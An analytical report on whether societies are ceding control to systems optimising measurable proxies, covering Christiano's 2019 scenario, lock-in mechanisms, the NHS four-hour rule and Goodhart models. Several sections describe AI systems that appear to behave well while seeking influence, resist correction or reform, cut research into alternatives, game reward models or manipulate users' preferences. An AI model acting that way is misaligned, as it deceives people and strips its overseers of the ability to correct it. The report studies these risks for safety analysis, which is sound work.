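# Are societies ceding control to systems that optimise measurable proxies? The evidence since 2019

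## The 2019 scenario and what it predicts

Companies and governments often cannot measure what they want, so they measure something close to it and work to raise that instead. A social media company counts clicks, a chatbot developer collects ratings from users, and a large employer scores applications. The measured quantity is a proxy, and what it stands for, such as a user who is better off or a good hire, is the target. Machine learning, in which computer systems use data to improve at a task, has made proxies much easier to raise. Some AI researchers fear that society could come to depend on systems that score well on proxies, while people lose the ability to correct those systems. The best-known statement of this fear is *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI.

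The problem with proxies is much older than AI. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once people are under pressure to raise it. Theorists distinguish four variants, according to why the proxy and the target diverge. For example, a city wants to be safe but cannot measure safety directly, so its police count reported crimes. CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, feeds such counts into decisions about officers' pay and promotion. Officers can then lower the count by preventing crime or by not recording it. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) reports that American cities became much safer at first, but that officers also came to underreport and misreport crime on a wide scale. One year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers in interviews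 put the real fall at about 40%. These figures are rough, since Clarke took them from a podcast. Still, crime fell a good deal even by the officers' estimate, so the count tracked real crime for part of its fall before diverging from it.

### Part I: getting what you measure

Christiano expected a real AI catastrophe to have a gradual part and an abrupt part. He argued against the stock picture, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and overpowers everyone. Part I of his essay describes the gradual part.

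The scenario begins with an asymmetry between goals that can be pursued by trial and error and goals that can't. Suppose a campaigner wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. She can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or she can build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to search for the message most likely to win him over. If she instead wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, no quick experiment will tell her whether she has succeeded, so she has to understand the question herself. Christiano lists other such pairs: raising someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live well, increasing wealth on paper versus increasing real control over resources, and reducing reported crime versus preventing crime.

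People already find the measurable half of each pair easier. Christiano argues that machine learning widens the difference because it lets people test a huge number of strategies and search through far more possible actions than any human planner could. Tobias Baumann objected in the comments that people and organisations have always optimised what is easy to measure, and asked why AI should make this worse. Christiano answered that "machine learning" mostly refers to techniques that try many things and do more of what works, or that predict what will work and then do it. Such techniques need a score to determine what works. He agreed that AI doesn't have to work this way, so this step of the argument is a claim about one family of methods, and better methods could make it false.

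Institutions then come to rely on the results. Companies deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, which is a fair guide for a while, but eventually they increase profit mostly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, but eventually they do this by hiding their own failures and pressing citizens not to complain. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to have an effect, but their advisers only make them believe they have had one. None of this requires fiercer competition than there is now. In a later exchange with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, Christiano explained that firms, governments and individuals all have mixed aims, and that those who pursue the measurable ones do better and so gain control of a growing share of resources.

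Christiano expects people to push back and to succeed for a time, by improving bad proxies and forbidding the worst abuses. But as the arrangement grows more complex, people can no longer work out the repairs by reasoning. They hand the work over to further systems, which they have selected by trial and error and which need a proxy of their own. Eventually, a very large number of systems, each optimising something simple, together resist large attempts at reform. Human deliberation about the future, which Christiano thinks steers society now, continues but has less and less influence.

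In Part I of Christiano's scenario, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and states that slow the adoption of these systems fall behind economically and militarily. Many citizens vaguely sense a problem but can't identify it. This makes Part I hard to test, because Christiano predicts rising profits and satisfaction scores, which we would also see if the systems worked. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the target independently of the proxy, as the officers' interviews did in New York.

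### Part II and the later clarifications

Part II is a separate claim, about systems that seek influence. Training reinforces behaviour that scores well. A system whose underlying aim was to gain influence would also score well, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence, so a test for good behaviour would reward systems that only appeared to behave well. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would by default. If they spread, he expected people to lose control suddenly, when a war, cyberattack or natural disaster set off failures across many automated systems at once, and to be unable to recover it. He later told Ngo that people get what they measure in Part I but not in Part II. By that distinction, a feed full of clickbait is not evidence for Part II, because it delivers the clicks it was optimised for.

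Both parts assume that people have failed to solve what Christiano calls intent alignment. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he defined this as an AI system trying to do what its users want it to do. The essay gives no probability of failure, but in the comments Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, complained that the essay led readers to think that no robot armies would seize control in these scenarios. Christiano conceded that Part I was misleading about timing. He expected dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before an explosive acceleration of technology, so to an onlooker the period in Part I "could be pretty brief". He suggested that about a year might pass between things going seriously wrong and an open takeover by machines. He gave Filan a related estimate of one to five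 years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought people would struggle to take work back from AI systems during such a period, because no other way of getting things done would be comparably efficient and because the systems, once they did most of the world's work, could collectively prevent the change. He compared the human position to that of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing happen, and can never find out who is responsible.

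If Christiano is right about the pace, the absence of his end state in 2026 is only weak evidence against him. Evidence since 2019 can still show whether the early steps are under way, though readers have disagreed about what would qualify. In a comment on the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether it described a future catastrophe at all, since existing machine learning already seemed to him to be making the kind of problems described in Part I much worse.

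Ngo raised a different objection. He took Part I to be about narrow, non-agentic AI, which handles one kind of task and does not plan towards goals. He thought such systems might become very good at manipulating people's emotions, but much of what Christiano described, such as hiding the failures of the police from every survey, seemed to him to need general reasoning and long-range planning. Christiano replied that he had not made that distinction, and Ngo then added a note to his critique saying that his reading was apparently not the intended one and that he no longer fully endorsed that part of the critique. The systems Christiano had in mind may understand the world in great detail, but their developers work by trial and error, choosing systems by their results without knowing why they work. In the same exchange, Ngo offered Facebook's news feed as a weak case of software steering the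 future towards political polarisation. Christiano rejected the example because he thought the feed steers towards polarisation in roughly the sense that a toaster steers the world towards more toast. He considered A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and keeps the one that scores better, much closer to real steering. Studies of feeds can therefore show whether a proxy has diverged from its target, but they are much weaker evidence that anything is steering the future.

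### How the failure could become permanent

The essay says little about why people would not simply switch the systems off, which is an important gap. Clarke addressed it in 2020, during a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Part I does not require anyone to die, so Clarke reasoned that it would be a permanent disaster only through lock-in, where a system becomes harder to reverse until reversing it is no longer practical.

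Some of Clarke's five mechanisms mainly cause delay. One is short-term incentives. A police chief who gives up a biased but cheap crime-prediction algorithm may see reported crime rise and miss the next promotion, so each department keeps the algorithm even if all of them would prefer a world without it. Another is regulatory capture, in which the people who profit from a system lobby to keep it. Clarke cites the $17 million that Facebook spent on lobbying the US government. A third is genuine ambiguity. Defenders of the system can point to good figures because the system optimises those figures, while critics have only a sense that life is not as good as it could be.

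The two remaining mechanisms could make the delay permanent. The first is dependency and deskilling. Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that electricity would eventually make the future worse. People would dispute the finding and look for modifications, but almost certainly wouldn't give up electricity. If machines did the work of most doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools would close, and after a while nobody could take the work back. The second mechanism is opposition from the systems themselves. This could be as modest as an automated police service giving better protection to people who don't file complaints. More general systems might cut funding for research into alternatives, or scatter people's attention over many issues, making it harder for people to act together.

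Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the 2019 essay, thought that dependency and opposition explained most of the risk. Christiano took a similar view. In a later remark that a commenter copied under the essay, he called the catastrophic versions of Part I a form of misaligned power-seeking, and said that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become locked in. This makes Part I much closer to Part II than the essay suggests. On his view, evidence of heavy dependence would not by itself show that a failure was permanent.

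Shah also criticised the crime-prediction example, saying it was not clear to him that a city would be better off with higher crime, higher costs and only human bias. Clarke agreed that an algorithm with an easy-to-measure goal can sometimes be the better choice, and added that the risk of it becoming entrenched should also be counted. Any study of a flawed proxy should likewise compare it with what people did before, which seldom avoided proxies either.

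Clarke used historical cases as evidence that the mechanisms are real. Short-term incentives, lobbying and doubt delayed action on climate change until some of the damage was irreversible. Early farmers may have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers, yet farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours, and after some generations they could not have gone back. Clarke considers the colonisation of New Zealand the closest parallel. Māori tribes gained from trade with the British at first, and each needed guns because its rivals had them. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. By 1872 the British had gained substantial influence over the country's future, partly by purchase and later by broken agreements, confiscation and war. Clarke rightly calls this reasoning far from decisive. Lock-in happened in all of these cases, and Clarke leaves the search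 for cases where the same mechanisms failed to produce it to future work. Without such cases, the historical evidence shows that lock-in is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

### Institutions that need people

A second version of the story puts less weight on proxies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger part, the paper argues, is that these institutions cannot function without human labour and thought. Employers need workers, who then have wages to spend, so the economy produces what they want. Governments need taxpayers, and they need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. An ideology needs living believers, so one that ruins its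 believers tends to disappear with them. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Labour's share of US output, for example, has stayed near 60% for more than a century.

AI could remove this dependence. If machines did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, the state would no longer rely on their taxes, and an automated security force would contain nobody who might refuse orders. The nearest existing comparison in Kulveit and colleagues is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so has less need to listen to its citizens. The comparison is only partial, since even a rentier state needs human soldiers and clerks.

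Fixing one area can also weaken another. A government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would replace the lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

Unlike Christiano's scenario, this one does not require intent alignment to fail. Kulveit and colleagues think the drift could occur even while every AI system follows its instructions, and they say that aligning individual systems is not enough to prevent it. Proxies could make the drift worse, because where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may obtain those rewards more effectively than people did. Evidence about misleading metrics therefore bears mainly on Christiano's version, while evidence about how much work and judgment people hand over bears on both. Kulveit and colleagues make a conceptual argument and offer no new data,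 but they suggest things to measure, including AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A revised version of the paper appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Critics have begun to respond, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption that such scenarios share.

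### What can be checked

The scenario's steps are easier to check than its outcome, because nobody can observe in advance whether human reasoning will one day lose its power to steer society. Each step could turn out to be false.

1. Proxy and target come apart. Where a system optimises clicks, ratings or some other proxy, an independent measure of the target should improve less than the proxy does, or get worse. If both improve together, the claim fails for that system.
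2. The gap grows with optimisation. More training, wider search or a more capable system should make it larger. A gap that stays the same, or shrinks as developers improve their methods, would count against Christiano's view of what machine learning adds to an old problem.
3. Dependence grows. People and institutions should hand over more decisions and keep fewer of the skills and alternatives they would need to take them back. Heavy use is not enough to show this, because a user who can stop tomorrow at little cost does not depend on the system.
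4. Correction fails more often. Christiano expects repairs to work at first, so one successful repair does not refute him. He predicts a trend, in which people take longer to notice a problem, rely on further automated proxies to fix it, and meet more resistance when they try. Prompt and lasting repairs, continuing as systems became more capable, would be strong evidence against him. People did eventually catch the misreporting under CompStat, and this claim is what separates Part I from the long history of bad metrics to which CompStat belongs.

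## Harm from a bad measure and loss of human control

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, where Christiano's essay appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz read Part I as a description of the present and suspected that it showed "current events being a general gradual collapse". He added that such problems were already bad before machine learning. He was more careful about Part II, writing that machine learning was not exactly producing influence-seeking systems yet, but that some algorithms already gained influence, drew more attention because of it, and so gained more. He ended by asking what one should do if all this has already happened. Another commenter, John Maxwell, suggested getting a job at a company that controls an important algorithm.

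Maxwell's suggestion only makes sense if companies do control their algorithms. Mowshowitz leaves this out of his reading. He gives reasons to think that bad measures do a lot of harm, but hardly any to think that nobody could change them. He comes closest when he claims that civilisation has little ability left to get anything it can't measure quickly. That would be a serious loss of control if true, but his only evidence is that appeals to unmeasured concerns almost never persuade anyone, even on LessWrong.

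In Christiano's scenario, the failure comes only when attempts to fix misleading metrics stop working. Such metrics would be common both early in the process and at the end, so the way to distinguish the two stages is to look at what happens when somebody tries to fix a metric.

### Why people confuse the two

Part of the confusion comes from the essay itself. Christiano writes that, over the short term, the forces taking control from people look much like corporate lobbying, or like an agent who serves his own interests instead of his employer's. Early evidence for his scenario would therefore look like evidence of ordinary institutional trouble. Ben Pace's *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion* (2020), a summary of the essay and its comments, labelled all of Part I "Failure by loss of control". Pace left open how far civilisation is already collapsing in this way.

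Harm from a bad measure and loss of human control also feel alike to the person affected. Someone whose social media feed makes her miserable can't change how it ranks posts, and it makes no practical difference to her whether the company's engineers could.

Some of the other commenters did separate harm from loss of control. Tobias Baumann pointed out that companies and other organisations regularly seek influence, which can do harm, but that people can usually keep this in check to some degree. Carl Shulman based the distinction on whether people could still reverse things. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and would largely undo problems such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had lost the power to reverse things, the loss would continue until they had almost no control over the future. He therefore expected one extreme or the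 other, with little time in between. A commenter called SoerenMind doubted that partly aligned AI would lead to better-aligned AI, because such a system might aim at the wrong thing when asked to improve alignment. SoerenMind argued that people would therefore need to be able to check its solutions, and that if they could do that, supervising AI would already be fairly easy.

Harm from a bad measure and loss of human control can each occur without the other. For example, a bank's scoring program might wrongly reject thousands of good borrowers, some of whom lose a house or a business as a result. The harm is serious, but the bank still has control because it could switch the program off tomorrow and go back to using loan officers.

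Christiano described the opposite case in his replies to Shulman. He thought developers could probably train a system to do whatever it predicts will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable, and that such a system would avoid killing anyone. But when things had gone badly wrong, the videos would "still look fine", and recognising the problem would require facts too complicated for people to understand. Everyone could be content with this system but unable to correct it, because they couldn't see what was wrong.

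### Three meanings of "we have lost control"

People who say that humans have lost control of a technology may mean that its users have no say in how it works, although the company that runs it does. Users can't inspect a ranking formula or vote on it, and they may lose their contacts if they leave the platform. But the company's executives can change the formula, and a legislature may be able to compel them to. The complaint is about how power is divided among people, and laws or competition could address it.

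They may instead mean that the company can't control its own system. Its engineers might not know why the system behaves as it does, or every correction might produce a new fault. The company can often still withdraw the product, and if it won't, a regulator or a court may be able to force it to.

Or they may mean that nobody can stop or correct the system, including its users, the company and the state. In Christiano's example, a military leader issues an order and finds it ignored. The leadership panics and responds strongly, but the response runs into the same problem. Only this last situation is loss of control as defined here, where people no longer have any realistic way to notice, contest and reverse what a system does.

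Evidence for one of these meanings can be evidence against another. When a company changes its feed over its users' protests, the change shows that the users have no say, but also that the company can steer its product. When a company leaves a harmful system running, the evidence is harder to interpret, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is unwilling or unable to change it. The difference may only become clear when somebody forces the company to try.

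### The strict definition of permanent disempowerment

People might later regain control of a system that nobody can stop today. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a failure-mode analysis, examines how AI could lead to catastrophe and which safeguards would have to fail, but does not estimate a probability. It defines the gravest outcome, permanent human disempowerment, as the permanent loss of both humanity's meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation or a finite interruption of control does not qualify.

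Under this definition, people can be numerous and prosperous and still be disempowered. To have meaningful influence, they must be able in practice, through their institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. They do not have to supervise every action or understand every component of a system.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two quantities that are easy to run together. The first, H(t), runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much effective influence people have at time t. The second is a conditional probability:

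Q = P(people avoid permanent loss of influence | a hazardous process F occurs)

If an automated system shut people out of important decisions for a month, but they had a reliable way to restore the old arrangement, H would be low that month while Q stayed high. H could also be high and Q low, if people still made the decisions but were likely to lose that ability for good. Neither number is enough to establish that permanent disempowerment has already happened, since a low H may be temporary and a low Q is a forecast. The paper gives no way to measure H and does not estimate either quantity.

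The definition requires permanence, which nobody can observe in the present, so a claim of permanent disempowerment always rests on an argument about why humanity could not regain its influence. The definition also leaves open how influence is divided among people. If a few executives held nearly all of it, humanity might still count as having influence, although most people would have none. The definition is useful for judging claims about the end state that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but it is far too demanding for a study of one feed or one hiring program. It also describes a much larger loss than situational disempowerment, in which a person holds false beliefs or acts against their own values in a given situation.

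### Five questions for a single case

The following set of questions was devised for this report and does not appear in any of the works discussed here. The questions apply to one system at a time, whereas the scenario's claims about growing dependence and failing correction are about trends across many systems.

1. Is there a demonstrated gap between proxy and target? This requires an independent measure of the target, and ideally a comparison with what would have happened without the system. A gap alone doesn't prove that people are worse off overall.
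2. Can those affected, or an overseer, see the gap? Published data would help, and so would a researcher with access to the records or an employee who speaks out. Christiano expects people to catch crude deceptions for a long time. A system that tampered with its own cameras, for example, would probably leave hints beforehand that a weaker AI could recognise.
3. Does someone have the authority and the means to change the measure or stop the system? A minister may have legal power over a piece of software that nobody in the ministry knows how to replace.
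4. Has anyone done so, how fast and at what cost? Authority that nobody has used is hard to judge. The kind of cost matters as well. People may keep a system because stopping it would mean giving up a real benefit, or because the alternatives have disappeared, and only the disappearance of alternatives amounts to dependence.
5. Do the effects, or the cost of reversal, grow with time? Growth suggests lock-in, but the starting level matters too. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about the gap between what AI can do and what people can control. It may widen while safeguards remain adequate, or stay constant at a level that is already unsafe.

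Question 1 tests for harm, and the other four test for control. The bank in the example above would do badly on question 1 and well on the rest. Christiano's pleasing system is harder to assess, because nobody could see the gap between the measure and the target, let alone demonstrate it. When researchers have found no gap, it matters whether they had an independent measure of the target or had no way to look.

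### The four-hour rule in English emergency departments

Hospitals are a good test case because they had proxies with strong incentives attached well before machine learning was common. In 2004 England's National Health Service (NHS) began requiring emergency departments to see, treat, and admit or discharge patients within four hours. The rule was meant to reduce crowding, which studies consistently associate with higher death rates and longer hospital stays, according to Medical Xpress' *Should we scrap the target of a maximum 4-hour wait* (2017). The NHS calls this limit a target, but in this report's terms it is a proxy for the target of prompt and effective emergency care, so "the four-hour rule" is a less confusing name.

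The rule first covered 98% of patients, and the government lowered this to 95% in November 2010. Hospitals had strong reasons to comply. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that some managers lost their jobs over poor waiting times. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the 95% level in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, but received only about $140 on average for treating a patient. Departments installed software that tracked each patient's wait and alerted doctors as the limit approached, and most employed staff to monitor patients' progress.

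Gruber and colleagues could not test whether raising the proxy improved care by comparing hospitals with and without the rule, because it applied to all of them. They also could not compare waiting times before and after the rule, because no systematic data exist from before 2004. Instead they used a method called bunching, which relies on the way people cluster at a threshold. The records show a very large spike in departures right at four hours. They estimated how waits would have been distributed without the limit, and used the difference to work out how the rule had changed treatment and deaths. This works only if the patients whom staff hurried along resemble the others. If doctors had hurried the healthiest patients, a lower death rate among them would mean little. The researchers compared several patient characteristics and found little meaningful difference, but this check can't rule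 out differences that the records don't capture.

Gruber and colleagues found clear signs of gaming. Staff admitted more patients to wards to meet the time limit, and these extra patients used hardly any additional resources. The researchers infer that the admissions were placeholders, made to stop the clock whether or not the patient needed a bed. The extra admissions also raised government payments to hospitals for inpatient care by roughly 5%.

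The rule nevertheless seems to have saved lives. Affected patients waited 21 minutes (8%) less on average. Those who would have waited more than four hours without the rule, but waited less than four hours with it, had their waits cut by an average of 59 minutes. Deaths among affected patients fell by 14% within 30 days. The reduction was 3% by one year, partly because more patients in the comparison had died by then. The published version (2023) reports the same 21-minute and 14% figures.

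Shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, seem to have saved these lives. If the admissions had saved them, the apparent gaming would have benefited patients. Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to separate the two explanations. The rule's effect on waiting differed between patients with more and less severe conditions, but its effect on admissions did not. Its effect on admissions differed between times when the wards were more and less crowded, but its effect on waiting did not. The effect on deaths varied with severity but not with crowding, as would be expected if shorter waits were the cause. Most of the reduction in deaths also came from conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment. However, these comparisons between groups are not causal evidence, according to a VoxEU column on the study.

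The answer to question 1 is yes, there is a demonstrated gap, but the rule also brought a large net benefit. Someone who had seen only the spike at four hours and the pointless admissions could easily have concluded that the rule was hurting patients. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research institute, puts the cost at £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of life in good health, about what the NHS routinely accepts for a new treatment. The Independent reported an estimate of up to 15,000 lives saved a year. Both figures come from the same research and depend on its assumptions, so neither is an independent check.

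On question 2, overseers could see the gap much better than patients could. The spike is plain in hospital records, which Gruber and colleagues obtained, along with official mortality data, under a data-sharing agreement. Patients don't know their place in the queue, and a patient admitted shortly before the four-hour mark would struggle to find out why. Staff could see the gap and talked about it openly. A medical student quoted in the study complained that a patient's name lit up "like a Christmas tree" after three hours and that managers then cared only about moving the patient on. A nurse, however, recalled people spending 12 hours on trolleys before the rule. In a newspaper opinion piece, *The four-hour A&E target is a sham*, Galloway, a professor who works in emergency care, accused hospitals of gaming their figures for March 2024. An opinion piece is weak evidence that the gaming took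 place, but this one shows that insiders can object in public.

Question 3 has a fairly clear answer, because the government set the rule and could change it. It lowered the required share in 2010, and the fine fell to about $170 per late patient in 2015. Matt Hancock, as health secretary, hinted that he might abolish the rule after a review by NHS England, the body that runs the service. What could replace it was less certain. In a 2017 debate in the medical journal *The BMJ*, the emergency consultants Adrian Boyle and Ian Higginson argued for keeping the rule because there was no realistic alternative for keeping departments running smoothly.

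On question 4, the government took almost six years to relax the rule from 98% to 95%, and hospitals were still working under it in 2024. This delay doesn't show that ministers were unable to act faster. Hancock's hint that the rule might be abolished drew warnings that patients could die as a result. The main drawback of abolition was thus that patients would lose the rule's benefits, and a government that keeps a rule for this reason is exercising control. Boyle and Higginson's argument is closer to a claim of dependence, but the view of two doctors in a debate is weak evidence for it.

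Question 5 is the hardest to answer. The four-hour limit has stayed much the same while medicine has changed. *What does the NHS England review of waiting times mean*, from the British health think tank the King's Fund, notes that some patients who would once have stayed overnight now have longer investigations in the emergency department and then go home. The limit suits these patients less well, so the gap between the proxy and good care could grow even if nobody pushed harder on the proxy. Removing the limit may also have become more expensive as departments built their software, staffing and routines around it. Gruber and colleagues can't settle this, because their method holds technology constant and estimates only the short-term effect of the incentive.

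## Mathematical models of optimising a proxy

The four-hour rule both produced pointless admissions and saved lives. Simple mathematical models help explain how both can happen, and when raising a proxy stops helping or starts to do harm. Their conclusions are exact but apply only where their assumptions hold.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation that breaks the statistical relationship between a proxy and the goal it stands for. It distinguishes four kinds by cause.

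- Regressional: the proxy contains noise, so selecting high scores also selects luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: the relationship holds in the ordinary range and fails outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it can handle, so its readings no longer track the damage.
- Causal: acting on the system changes the link between proxy and goal. Someone who picks a windy site and fills it with windmills slows the wind there.
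- Adversarial: other people respond to the proxy with goals of their own. In a possibly legendary story from colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

The unrecorded crimes under CompStat and the placeholder admissions in English hospitals are both examples of the adversarial kind. Every imperfect proxy is subject to the regressional kind, according to Manheim and Garrabrant, but *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy a proxy is can adjust for the noise. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the proxy and the goal can change sharply and with little warning.

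A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters for any study of a real system, because if every imperfect proxy has a regressional gap, finding one is not by itself evidence that anything has gone wrong.

### Choosing the best of many options

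Suppose an employer tests n applicants and hires the one with the highest score. Each applicant has a true value V, and the test adds an error E. Both are independent standard normal variables, meaning that they follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is V + E. Since V and E vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

E[V | score = u] = u / 2

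The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score among ten applicants averages 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18. The expected true value of the person hired is half of this, 1.09.

| Applicants | Expected score of the person hired | Expected true value of the person hired | Expected true value of the best applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
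| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The score overstates the hire's true value by an average of 1.09 with ten applicants and 2.29 with a thousand, so an employer who takes scores at face value will be more disappointed after a wider search. But a wider search also finds a better hire on average, and with any number of applicants the employer gets about 71% of the value that a perfect test would have delivered. A wider search helps even when the test is much noisier. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the score reflects true value, yet the hire's expected true value rises from about 0.5 with ten applicants to about 1.0 with a thousand.

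Christiano's scenario predicts that the gap between the proxy and the target grows with optimisation. The gap also grows in this model, even though more search improves the target. To distinguish his scenario from ordinary noise, a study therefore has to report whether the target rose or fell, as well as whether the gap widened.

### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring result depends on the test error being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy, whose tails shrink so slowly that it has no average. If the test error follows a Cauchy distribution, the typical top score among ten applicants is about 5, and an applicant with that score has an expected true value of about 0.4. Among a thousand applicants, the typical top score is about 460 and the expected true value is below 0.01, so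 the employer would have done better to stop searching earlier. Nobody has a true value anywhere near 460, so a score that high almost certainly comes from a huge error, and the employer learns almost nothing about the applicant from it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that how bad the outcome is depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They call the law weak when over-optimising is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. The Cauchy example is weak because the error is independent of true value and so does not favour worse applicants. The hire's expected value therefore falls to that of a random applicant but no lower.

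The same distinction applies to chatbots. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and the chatbot learns to score well on it. They usually add a KL penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the reward model's error has light tails, loosening this penalty can raise true usefulness without limit. If the error has heavy tails, some chatbots can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The penalty fails in the heavy-tailed case because a chatbot can give slightly more probability to a few responses with enormous errors, which greatly increases its average reward but hardly changes its overall behaviour. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward models and found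 results consistent with light-tailed error. This is evidence against such a failure in the models they tested, though they warn that future sources of reward may be different.

### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can do more damage when a system raises it by using up something else that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which this must happen. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person can act only through an AI system, and gives it a proxy that omits at least one attribute. The attributes share limited resources, so once these are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. The system then maximises the proxy.

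The example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the model caps the sum of the attributes' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

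If revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, the total is 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, the total rises to a maximum of 20, when every attribute is 5. Someone who stopped observing at that point would conclude that the proxy worked. After that, the total falls because diversity and well-being lose more than revenue and engagement quality gain. If no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy peaks when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are both zero. The total is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

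The decline occurs because the proxy gives the system no reason to preserve any of an omitted attribute. If some of it is left, the system can trade it for a little more of a measured one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name:

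1. Any sufficiently large change to the world, in whatever direction, is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute are one way to satisfy this, given some further technical assumptions.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the feed example, a floor at zero limits the loss, whereas a community whose well-being could become extremely bad would have no such protection.

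Under these conditions, the result holds for every incomplete proxy in which more of each measured attribute counts as better, and for every method of optimising it. However, the model assumes that the system can trade any attribute against any other, whereas real attributes are often linked. The four-hour rule's measure left out survival, which improved anyway because faster treatment keeps some patients alive.

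The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person revise the proxy or switch the system off at regular intervals, loss is no longer guaranteed. A gain is still not guaranteed, because a system could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny increase in the proxy, and the only safe choice with such a system is to switch it off at once. They therefore also assume that the system wastes nothing, giving up an omitted attribute only in exchange for more of the proxy. The person can then make steady progress by always including the attributes that currently matter most in the proxy and revising it before conditions change much.

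This remedy works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not interfere with their revisions. Christiano expects similar conditions to fail. The theorem describes the damage if nobody corrects the proxy, but it gives no reason to think that people will stop correcting it.

### Systems that change the person who rates them

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people's preferences stay fixed, but a feed or chatbot may raise its score by changing what its users like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this using a person's "cognitive state", meaning the beliefs, preferences and emotions that affect their ratings. The system's actions can change this state, and the person can then rate the same action differently.

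In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100, but once he believes them, he rates it at +100. If the system keeps showing them, Bob's running total is −100 after one round, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives in each round will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans more than two rounds ahead.

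Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible states, where the change between them is irreversible and everything is predictable. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if it makes the long-run average rating higher than it could ever be otherwise. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly have this objective, because they add up clicks or other engagement as users provide it.

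Shortening a system's planning horizon does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets immediate clicks but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a system that plans only one step ahead will always recommend it, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

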